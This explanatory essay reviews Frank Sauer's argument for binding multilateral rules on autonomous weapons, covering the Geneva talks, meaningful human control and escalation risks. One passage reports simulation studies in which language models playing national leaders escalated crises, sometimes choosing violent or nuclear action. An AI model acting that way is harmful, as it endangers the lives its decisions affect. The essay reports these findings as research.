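# Frank Sauer's case for multilateral regulation of autonomous weapons systems

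## What did Frank Sauer argue in 2020, and what was holding up the Geneva talks?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A few such weapons have existed for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Progress in artificial intelligence, especially computer vision, now lets engineers give many more kinds of weapon the same capacity. Since 2014, governments have discussed in Geneva whether international law should limit autonomous weapons, which they call "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately.

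*Stepping back from the brink*, by Frank Sauer, a researcher at Bundeswehr University Munich, a university of the German armed forces, argues that multilateral regulation of autonomy in weapons is "difficult, yet imperative and feasible". The article came out online on 3 February 2021, in an issue of the International Review of the Red Cross dated April 2020, and describes the debate as it stood at the end of 2020. By regulation Sauer means a legally binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. He considers it difficult because the subject does not fit the usual language of arms control and because armed forces value what they would have to give up. He considers it imperative because the long-term dangers, such as a war that escalates at machine speed and the affront to human dignity when an algorithm decides to kill, outweigh the short-term military gain. His claim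 that it is feasible is more limited. He lays out steps by which states could build up a norm of human control, but he expected no breakthrough while presidents Trump, Xi and Putin were in power, and thought the Geneva talks would probably yield only "soft law", meaning a declaration or a set of best practices that binds nobody.

According to the article's author note, Sauer is a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of experts that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations pressing for a treaty. Sauer was therefore not a neutral judge of the weapons' risks and benefits. Sauer's *List of Publications* also includes a book on the non-use of American nuclear weapons and studies of drones and strategic stability. The article does not simply repeat the campaign's position. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* had called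 for a comprehensive ban in 2016, but by 2020 Sauer had dropped the word "ban" in favour of a positive duty of human control. Sauer and the political scientist Elvira Rosert had also criticised the campaign for modelling itself too closely on earlier campaigns against other weapons.

### The talks from 2014 to 2020

The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties. The convention sets out general terms, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as Protocol IV, which bans lasers designed to blind. A binding rule on LAWS could take the form of a further protocol. The parties decide by consensus, a custom that the convention's text does not strictly require, so any one state can block a proposal. Consensus means that any agreement has the military powers behind it, but it also lets the least willing state set the pace. Sauer wrote in 2016 of the CCW's reputation as a place "where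 good ideas go to die a slow death". In a 2024 submission, Russia defended consensus decisions and called moving the issue to any other forum counterproductive.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to convene informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is open to every party, as well as to other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups. It met for five days in 2017, ten in 2018 and seven in 2019. By 2018 it was considering four options: a binding instrument, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, or no further legal measures. A year later it was still considering the same four and had not agreed on any of them.

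The group did agree on eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019. They affirm that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to such weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Other principles cover legal reviews of new weapons, risk assessment during design and testing, and the protection of civilian research. The last principle to be added, in 2019, is that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful. The principles create no new obligations for states. Sauer counts only five of the eleven as legal in nature and finds no reference to ethics in any of them, although the preamble mentions "relevant ethical perspectives".

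In the same month the parties first instructed the group to produce something specific. The group was to flesh out "aspects of the normative and operational framework" over ten days in 2020 and further days in 2021, ahead of the CCW's next review conference. Because of the pandemic, the group postponed its first meeting of 2020, eventually holding it partly online, and had to shelve the second. When Sauer finished the article, nobody knew when or how the talks would resume.

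### Where the states stood

Almost every government at the talks accepted that LAWS raise serious legal, strategic and ethical questions, but they disagreed about whether new law was needed. Russia was the most prominent of those that thought it wasn't, and argued that faithfully implementing existing rules would address the concerns. The United States wanted to keep exploring how armed forces could use autonomy in selecting and attacking targets within humanitarian law. India, on Sauer's account, saw a chance to skip a stage of development and catch up with the high-tech militaries. Germany's foreign ministry was pleased with the 2019 outcome, calling it "an important milestone" and describing the guiding principles as a "politically binding regulation", although they are not legally binding.

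The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots saw the same outcome as progress "at a snail's pace". About thirty countries shared its demand to start negotiating a treaty immediately, and twenty-six of them were parties to the CCW, about a fifth of its membership. *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, an overview in the Indian journal Seminar, sorts governments into those that want a complete ban, those that find rules beyond existing law unnecessary or unworkable, and those that would regulate development. These categories are useful but don't show how impatient some diplomats had become. According to Sauer, some in Geneva seemed "outright annoyed" at being asked for yet another prohibition treaty after those on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

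States that see no gap in the law can argue that humanitarian law already binds states and persons whatever weapon they use. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, and a new treaty would not make the act more unlawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review new weapons for legality. The expert group accepted much of this in 2019, when it concluded that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. A further prohibition would therefore mainly affect weapons that pass those tests, and some of these might spare civilians. The United States, in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), said the new technology could help implement the law. Russia made a similar case, which Digital Watch's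 *UN GGE on LAWS* summarises as more accurate weapons and fewer unintentional strikes on civilians. On this view, a treaty would restrict only the states that obey the law, since others would ignore it.

Sauer already accepts that autonomous weapons are subject to law, so this argument does not answer his concerns. Humanitarian law governs how parties fight. It was not designed to keep two automated forces from starting a war by accident, which is a large part of his worry. It also does not settle how much a person must do when the weapon attacks. The group's 2019 report allows human responsibility to be exercised "in various ways across the life-cycle" of a weapon, and a government could read this as requiring only careful design and testing, followed by an order to launch. Both sides can therefore agree that existing law applies in full and still disagree about whether it is enough that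 some person is responsible for the weapon, or whether a person must also control its use of force.

### What armed forces expected to gain

Sauer names two causes of the deadlock. The first is conceptual. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so the usual method of defining a class of weapon and then counting or banning it does not work. The second is power politics, driven mainly by the military advantages expected from autonomous weapons.

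A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link to its operator. The link introduces a delay, an enemy can jam or hijack it, and its signals can give away the drone's position. A weapon that needs no link is stealthier and can keep fighting when communications fail. One person can also launch dozens or hundreds of such weapons at once, which cuts staffing costs and allows them to attack in swarms that overwhelm a defence and evade its fire. Sauer thinks the main motive for autonomy is the promise of completing the whole targeting cycle, from finding a target to attacking it, at machine speed. If one system has to wait for a distant human to respond, an opposing system that doesn't can strike first. Proponents add that machines without fear or anger might fight more lawfully than soldiers.

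Sauer writes throughout of "perceived" benefits, and he is right to be cautious, because in 2020 many of them were expected but not yet experienced. The expectation was enough to hold up the negotiations. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in March 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but added that it might face a competitor more willing to do so and would then have to decide how to compete. A government that reasons like this may dislike autonomous weapons and still refuse a treaty because it doubts that its rivals would comply. That doubt is hard to dispel, since an inspector cannot tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input.

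Drawing on a comparison of disarmament campaigns he made with Rosert, Sauer argues that earlier bans required states to give up less. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon when the CCW parties banned them in 1995, before armies had brought them into general use. The ban covered only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armed forces kept the ones they valued for measuring distances and guiding munitions. Landmines and cluster munitions were in wide use, but for specific tasks, and other weapons could partly replace them. Campaigners could also use photographs of mine victims and figures from field hospitals to turn a technical subject into a humanitarian one, and nearly everyone can imagine going blind. Autonomy causes no distinctive injury, because a shell does the same damage whether a person or a machine chose the target. It also has no substitute for buyers who want weapons that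 act faster than humans can react.

The comparison makes the older cases look a little easier than they were. Before the campaign against anti-personnel mines, armies considered them effective and indispensable, and only studies of past conflicts showed how little they had affected outcomes. Perceived military value can therefore fall, though autonomous weapons in 2020 lacked the long record of use that could be examined for mines.

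Mines and cluster munitions also differ from lasers in that they were banned outside the CCW. The CCW produced only weak restrictions on mines, so Canada led willing governments into a separate process that could decide by a two-thirds majority and resulted in the 1997 treaty. China, India and Russia stayed away. Norway led a similar process for cluster munitions, which resulted in a convention in 2008. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that both campaigns left the CCW after a single failed attempt, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two review cycles. With thirty supporters and no influential state ready to lead, that campaign was less able to start a separate process.

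### The arms control winter

The last obstacle Sauer describes is the decline of arms control in general. Even a modest treaty needs some trust among the great powers, and Sauer saw an "arms control winter" in which existing agreements were collapsing faster than anyone could write new ones. The article lists four, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had removed a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and ended in 2019. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights over members' territory, was "struggling"; the United States left in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was "faltering", and the UN sanctions it had lifted came back into force in September 2025.

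The fourth was New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, which Sauer feared might soon be gone. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and, as the Kyiv Independent reported, was extended for five years in February 2021, the month Sauer's article appeared. The treaty lasted longer than he had feared, but it expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally. The American government said it wanted a new kind of agreement that would include China. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear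 risks, but there were still no negotiations.

How much this explains about autonomous weapons is less certain. The four agreements concerned nuclear arms or military confidence between rivals, and their decay shows mainly that Washington and Moscow no longer accept limits on each other's terms. Treaties made without the great powers had a different history. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect on 22 January 2021, twelve days before Sauer's article went online, and Sauer mentions it as a possible exception whose effects were still unclear. The winter is a good reason to expect little from a forum where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto, but a weaker reason to rule out a treaty elsewhere. Conditions have since worsened there too. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) offers campaigners strategies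 for what its subtitle calls "challenging times".

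## What does Sauer mean by meaningful human control over weapons?

The drafters of a rule on autonomous weapons have to decide what it applies to, whichever forum they work in. Many diplomats thought this required a definition of LAWS, and they spent much of the first two or three years of the Geneva talks looking for one. Sauer calls this search "misconceived from the very beginning" and suspects that some of them lamented the missing definition mainly to justify delay.

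Earlier arms control depended on definitions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for counting nuclear weapons, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe relied on defining and counting military hardware. Because autonomy is mostly software, inspectors cannot see it the way they can see and count tanks. Sauer also quotes the researcher Maya Brehm, who observed that parts of an autonomous weapon system can be intangible and scattered over a wide area, so it is "far from clear" where the weapon begins and ends.

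### Functions instead of weapon types

Sauer takes a functional approach, looking at which steps of an attack a machine performs in place of a person. Every attack goes through a targeting cycle, in which the attacker finds, fixes, tracks, selects and engages a target and then assesses the effect. Machines already do some of this work in many weapons. For example, a drone that flies between waypoints by satellite navigation performs part of the finding without a pilot steering it. An autonomous weapon completes the whole cycle, including selecting and engaging the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls these two steps the "critical functions", and the debate centres on them because whoever performs them decides to use force.

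The Israeli Harpy is an autonomous weapon by this test. It is a loitering munition that waits over an area for sources of radar signals, then selects and attacks them without human supervision. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, and the Patriot missile defence system can also fire without human input.

Some governments tried to keep defences against incoming munitions out of the talks by calling them "automatic". They argued that an automatic system stays in one place and repeats a few programmed actions, while an autonomous one has more time and more room for manoeuvre. Sauer replies that engineers don't make this distinction. The car industry's standard for "driving automation", for example, describes its highest level as full vehicle autonomy. The functional approach applies to any machine that selects and engages targets, whatever its label or technology. Missile defences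 did this for decades without machine learning.

Sauer is mainly concerned with what the machine attacks. The debate began with fears of machines that target people, whereas autonomous fire at missiles and shells protects soldiers without endangering civilians in the same way. This helps explain why he prefers a positive duty of human control to a ban on a class of weapon. A ban on everything that selects and engages targets would prohibit Phalanx and Patriot unless the drafters wrote exceptions, and each exception would raise the problem of definition again. A duty of control can cover every use of force and require stricter human control in some situations than in others.

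Sauer's approach still needs definitions, because the duty has to describe the machines it covers. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) found that there was still no agreement in July 2026 on what "autonomous weapons" means. Sauer's argument shows that a usable description will have to name functions rather than types of hardware.

### The frigate and the tank

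The non-governmental organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". Sauer sets no single threshold for it, but distinguishes control by design from control in use. Control by design is a minimum standard of human-machine interaction that engineers build into the weapon, such as a display that shows operators what the weapon is about to attack and a way to stop the attack. Control in use depends on where the crew switches on the autonomous mode, for how long and against what.

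Suppose a frigate's combat system can fire at incoming anti-ship missiles without a human choosing each one. Sauer considers the system to be under human control if its designers limited it to such targets and the crew uses the autonomous mode only for brief periods in uncluttered surroundings at sea. People have then decided in advance what the system can shoot at and when.

Sauer contrasts this with a battle tank in a city, with an AI-enabled gun designed to speed up targeting. There a human must trigger every shell and have "sufficient situational awareness to make an informed decision", not merely press a button.

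The frigate shoots at munitions, whereas the tank may shoot at people. Few civilians are likely to be near a missile over open water, but many may be near a target in a city. The frigate needs its autonomous mode for minutes, while urban fighting can last for weeks. A missile may also arrive before a sailor can approve each shot, but this time pressure cannot justify autonomy by itself, because a tank crew under fire may have only seconds too. On Sauer's reasoning, the tank could presumably use an automatic defence that shoots down an incoming rocket, but not a gun that automatically fires back at the people who launched it.

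Sauer also considers a harder version of the frigate case, in which missiles and perhaps manned aircraft attack the ship in such numbers that only autonomous fire can save it. He thinks inadvertently endangering a pilot's life in such desperate self-defence could be acceptable in hindsight. A Harpy attacks military equipment that people may be operating, and nobody supervises its selection of targets. Sauer does not say how much control it would need, only that all targets other than incoming munitions "arguably" require more human involvement. His examples make the extreme cases clear but leave many of the cases in between to later negotiation.

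### Rival formulas

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was updated in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the system and the mission. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain that a defence against drones may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition in a city. Sauer makes much the same point with his examples of the frigate and the tank.

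Sauer wants a binding minimum standard of human control that applies to every country. The United States argues that humanitarian law already demands human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard could hamper its forces against enemies who ignore that standard. At the talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The wording matters because a commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon and have no influence over it afterwards. Mako and Al-Thani, however, understand the directive to require that operators can also intervene and override the system when necessary.

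The ICRC would set firmer limits. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, summarises its two-part approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones and those that directly target people. They would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. A Harpy could probably remain legal under such limits, since it targets radars. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, again called for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

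Sauer's position is closer to the ICRC's than his avoidance of the word "ban" suggests. If a human must make an informed decision before each shot at a person, no machine may select people on its own. The ICRC's version has a practical advantage, because a state can tell whether it has designed a weapon to attack people without first agreeing with others on what "meaningful" means.

The Geneva drafts were an attempt to combine the competing terms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for complying with international law. States should ensure it by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system can undertake autonomously. They should also ensure that a system can be deactivated in time and cannot significantly change its mission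 parameters without a human, for instance through machine learning during an operation. Another measure would restrict the weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter.

These measures cover both design and use, and most of the variables in Sauer's examples. But the draft treated control as a means of obeying the law. For Sauer, control should also prevent accidental escalation and protect human dignity, so an attack that breaks no rule of humanitarian law could still fail his test. The draft did not use the word "meaningful", and some campaigners noticed the change. The programme from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists an event during the September session whose title refers to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

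### The wording adopted in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, quotes the agreed characterisation. A lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", does so "in a way that results in loss of life", and acts "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

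This wording kept the functional approach. The December draft had also required the components to be "functionally integrated", which the group replaced with "operating together". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, thought the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it. Under the looser wording, a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery might count as part of an autonomous weapon, even if the battery could fire without the data. Governments might then have to include the station in their legal reviews of new weapons. Brehm's question about where a weapon begins and ends is still open.

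The reference to loss of life is harder to reconcile with Sauer, who considers lethality irrelevant because non-lethal force can also raise concerns. The December draft had mentioned loss of life only to say that non-lethal uses do not exclude a system. Shortly before the adoption, the chair limited the effect of the change. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, he recorded the understanding that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows, and that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. A ship's gun built to stop missiles could therefore qualify if it is capable of killing a pilot. He also distinguished between a category of targets, within which the system picks the objects, and a specific group picked by the people planning the attack, such as a particular formation. A Harpy sent to attack whatever radars it finds is given only a category,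 so it would still count as autonomous.

The agreed phrase on human control is "control and human judgment". The chair described this as a requirement when he presented the report a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-made transcript. He added that the report specifies how people exercise such control. As the chair and the delegates quoted it, the phrase omits "context-appropriate", and "human" now appears only before "judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, had strongly recommended linking "human" to both nouns. Greece, according to the United Nations transcript, preferred the earlier order but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the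 control.

Türkiye went further in narrowing the phrase. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law) and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Sauer could agree with the second point, as the frigate shows. On the first, Türkiye is right that the report creates no obligations, since the group's mandate was to formulate elements without deciding what kind of instrument they might become. But the phrase might still add to existing law if a treaty contained it. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair had moved the clause on control from the draft's section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to LAWS, which suggests he saw it as more than a restatement. Russia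 said after the adoption that states should decide for themselves what form control takes. The review conference in November did not resolve the question, because it ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

### Is the standard too vague to be law?

A phrase may seem useless as a legal standard if governments can accept it and still disagree about what it requires. In September 2025, after more than a decade of talks, delegations were still arguing over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs Into Details* (2025).

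Sauer's answer to a similar complaint about human dignity also applies to control. Humanitarian law already depends on terms that nobody can define exactly. It defines civilians only as people who are not combatants, and commanders have to assess proportionality case by case, without being able to put a number on it. Lawyers can also break control down into parts. The Deutscher Bundestag paper lists criteria that include understanding the system, being able to predict and monitor it, having effective means to intervene, and being able to attribute responsibility. It treats swarms and weapons that have lost their data link as special cases, where monitoring and intervening become difficult.

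The comparison with proportionality shows that a vague term can be law, but not that "meaningful human control" would restrain anybody, because some of the governments that would interpret the term deny that it adds anything. The concrete limits in the December draft would be a stronger basis for a treaty. An investigator may be unable to prove that control was meaningful, but can at least ask how many targets a weapon attacked, over what area and for how long.

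### Approval without control

A more serious difficulty is that a person can formally approve an attack but have little influence on it. Psychologists and engineers call people's uncritical trust in a system's functioning automation bias, and Sauer cites a study of the Patriot system as an example. He presents the bias as one of the dangers of autonomous weapons, since errors may go unnoticed, but it also weakens his remedy. Adding an operator restores only formal control if the operator accepts the system's output without question.

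Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza shows how this can happen at scale. Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in the first phase of the war that began in October 2023. Mako and Al-Thani write for the Lieber Institute that operators often spent only twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. They conclude that approval was often "little more than a rubber stamp". Automation bias may be only part of the explanation. Even an operator who distrusts a recommendation has little chance to check it in twenty seconds, and the armed forces set that pace and tolerated high civilian losses.

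Such approvals would not count as control by Sauer's standard for the tank, because the person lacks the awareness needed for an informed decision. But Lavender is not an autonomous weapon by Sauer's definition, because a human authorises the attack, and Sauer explicitly leaves aside autonomy in the earlier stages of the targeting cycle. The Geneva texts have the same gap. The December draft told states to prevent and mitigate automation bias, but only in systems that attack without human intervention, so an army could avoid the rules on LAWS by adding an operator who approves everything.

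A duty that applies to the use of force with any weapon could close this gap if it specified what approving an attack must involve. Mako and Al-Thani recommend minimum review protocols, systems that can better explain their recommendations, and stricter control for high-risk functions. Each of these measures would slow attacks, and armed forces want such systems in large part for their speed.

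## Do the dangers of autonomous weapons outweigh their military benefits?

Sauer most fears the speed that armed forces want from autonomous weapons. His strategic argument is that autonomy is mostly software, so it spreads quickly and no country keeps a lead for long. The weapons also have new weaknesses, because enemies can deceive them and their programs contain errors. When two automated forces face each other, they may start or widen a fight before people can stop it. Autonomous conventional weapons also put nuclear forces at risk, which gives a frightened government a reason to use its nuclear weapons early. Sauer's ethical argument, which is based on human dignity, does not depend on these strategic claims.

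Sauer had worked out most of the chain with the physicist Jürgen Altmann. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017), they used a Cold War distinction between two kinds of instability. In an arms race, one side's new weapons prompt the other to deploy its own. In a crisis, weapons are destabilising if they reward whoever attacks first and leave little time to check what is happening.

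### Has autonomy spread as fast as Sauer expected?

Sauer uses the spread of armed drones to predict how autonomous weapons will spread. By 2020, according to figures he takes from the think tank New America, thirty-eight countries had armed drones and twelve had carried out strikes with them. Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and the Islamic State group also had them. He expected autonomy to spread quickly through existing hardware, since anyone can copy software at almost no cost or steal it through a network. A nuclear programme, by contrast, needs ores and centrifuges, which other states can try to control. Most of the innovation in autonomy happens in companies and universities rather than the arms industry. Altmann and Sauer give the example of lidar, the laser sensors self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings, whose price had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

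In May and June 2021, a report to the UN Security Council made headlines by stating that lethal autonomous weapons systems had attacked fighters in Libya the year before. It was the first widely reported case, and it seemed to confirm the forecast. In a post for the ICRC later that year, Sauer wrote that it was unclear whether people had piloted the quadcopters remotely, and whether the quadcopters had targeted or hurt anyone. He also noted that similar loitering munitions had been on battlefields for at least a decade.

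Much of the autonomy reported from the war in Ukraine is limited to the last stretch of a drone's flight. An operator picks a target on a screen, and software then steers the drone to it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person has selected the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon by Sauer's definition. In an interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, the weapons analyst Paul Scharre described drones as still largely remote-controlled, though he warned that competition might force militaries to hand over control. He also disputed that the United States and China are in an arms race, since AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

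Governments plan to go further. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), China and Russia have set 2028 to 2030 as their target for major military automation, and the American Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by 2025. But so far the components of autonomy have spread faster than the practice of letting machines choose targets. Altmann and Sauer partly explain this by distinguishing crude autonomous weapons, which minor powers and perhaps armed groups could already assemble, from those that meet a professional army's standards. A military that copies a program still needs the sensors, the training data and the confidence that the weapon will not attack its own side. A technological leader might therefore keep its advantage for longer than Sauer expected. Rapid spread would also make the regulation he proposes harder to achieve, because a treaty cannot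 easily control software that anyone can copy.

### Deception and software errors

Removing the radio link protects a weapon from one kind of interference but exposes it to others. Sauer notes that in 2011 Iran was "seemingly able" to hijack an autonomously navigating American drone by feeding it false satellite positions. Image recognition can also fail in ways that no person would. Reflective tape on a stop sign can mislead a self-driving car, and researchers built a model turtle that a computer classified as a rifle. Carmakers can collect plenty of training data and test their cars on regulated roads, but armies have little data from real battles and face enemies who are trying to deceive them.

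Sauer also estimates that careful developers can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. A complex system such as the F-35 fighter has several million lines, and a program of 8 million would contain between 800 and 4,000 errors. Sauer's phrase "thousands of software errors" fits the upper part of that range. The number alone is weak evidence of danger, however, because many errors are harmless and the F-35 has a pilot. Updates add new errors, and engineers cannot remove a specific fault from a neural network as they can from ordinary code.

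Autonomy makes it less likely that somebody will notice a malfunction. A pilot who sees the aircraft misbehave can correct for it, while an unsupervised weapon may go on attacking the wrong things. Identical copies of a program will also tend to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a hundred soldiers probably won't. This part of the argument is well supported, but these risks also give commanders their own reasons for caution. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the prospect of weapons killing friendly troops faster than anyone can intervene encourages armed forces to keep people involved in the decision.

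### Could machines start a war by accident?

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of drones close together during a political crisis. Each side's software must react to signs of an attack within a split second, or the swarm could be lost. One side's software misreads sunlight glinting on metal as a rocket flame, its swarm fires, and the other fires back. Neither side could have tested the encounter in advance, because neither knows the other's software.

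Their evidence that algorithms can interact like this comes from commerce. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other's prices and drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. On 6 May 2010 high-speed trading programs played an essential role in a "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange. Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading and prevented further damage. The authors point out that no authority can impose such a pause on two hostile armies, as an exchange can on all its traders.

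The comparison shows that programs that work properly on their own can together produce a result that neither owner wanted. It doesn't show how often this would happen between armed forces. Trading programs interact all day with standing permission to trade, whereas governments decide when to arm their weapons and how close to send them. A state can also build circuit breakers into its own weapons without waiting for an international authority, but it may lose the battle if its weapons pause and the enemy's have no circuit breakers. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, described the idea that combat could become too fast for humans to control as a hypothesis of both Chinese and American scholars.

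Sauer's other main piece of evidence is a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from RAND, an American research institute. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong explains that they set it in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. They wanted to find out whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions. Players switched their weapons to full autonomy to signal resolve. In one case, the weapons then used force in a situation nobody had anticipated, when the players had not intended to fight.

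A war could plausibly start this way, since switching to full autonomy is meant to frighten the other side and also removes the person who could hold fire. But it happened once, in a game whose designers had to assume how future machines would behave, and the report describes itself as exploratory. The game also produced some evidence of a calming effect. Wong recalls that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", which suggests that the players had taken the loss of machines more calmly. A government may also find it easier to overlook the loss of a destroyer's drone than the loss of its crew. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from CNA, another American research organisation, stresses the opposite risk, that states may act more boldly when no personnel are in danger. Both effects come from removing people from the battlefield, which remotely piloted drones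 also do.

Experiments with control groups are rare. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran two tabletop exercises, reported in *Algorithmic Stability*, with twenty-nine players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers told one randomly chosen group how far a nuclear-armed rival had adopted AI and left the other group uncertain. The two groups' initial responses to the crisis did not differ significantly. CSIS takes this as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the exercises could not show this because both groups faced a rival with AI, humans made all the decisions, and twenty-nine players are too few to reveal a modest effect.

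Recent studies mostly concern AI that makes or advises on political decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study found similar results with twelve newer models. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models into simulated nuclear crises that it describes as "deliberately artificial". These results are a reason not to let a language model manage a crisis, but they do not show how a swarm would behave near a border. Sauer's rule would also not cover these models, because they recommend actions to people rather than select and attack targets. League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar game between two nuclear-armed rivals and answered "We Don't Know" to the question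 in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

### What Petrov's decision shows

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then several more. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He later said he had followed a gut feeling, found the supposed attack strange and did not fully trust the system. Sauer argues that no fully automated system could have made this decision, and that weapons fighting at machine speed would lose this "Petrov effect".

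Sauer places the alarm during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that he says the Soviets took as cover for a real attack. The exercise took place about six weeks later, in November. The error makes the episode seem more dramatic than it was, but it doesn't affect the point about human judgment. A bigger problem is that human judgment also failed in the same month as the alarm. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter pilot acting on orders shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

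Petrov also had time to think. Altmann and Sauer describe other false alarms, including one caused by a training tape mistakenly fed into a warning system, and explain that people could double-check because missiles take ten to thirty minutes to arrive. A sailor with four seconds to approve a shot could not do what Petrov did. Petrov's case therefore supports slowing decisions down more than it supports merely having a person approve them. His warning system only advised people, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to it.

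Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green are less pessimistic in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They observe that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. Better automated warning could also give leaders more time, a benefit that Sauer acknowledges. But the record of past accidents is only partly reassuring, because people handled them, and automated forces might leave people no chance to do so.

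### The threat to nuclear forces

The last step in the chain is what experts call entanglement, in which conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces or the radars and command networks they depend on. Sauer gives two American examples. Swarms developed from Perdix, a test programme for small drones, might one day find mobile missile launchers. Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship, was built to follow submarines, including those that carry nuclear missiles. A country that fears losing these forces may want to use them while it still can. Sauer does not claim that either system alone would upset the nuclear balance, and he notes that experts dispute whether submarines will become easy to find. But he thinks the perception of danger is enough to cause distrust.

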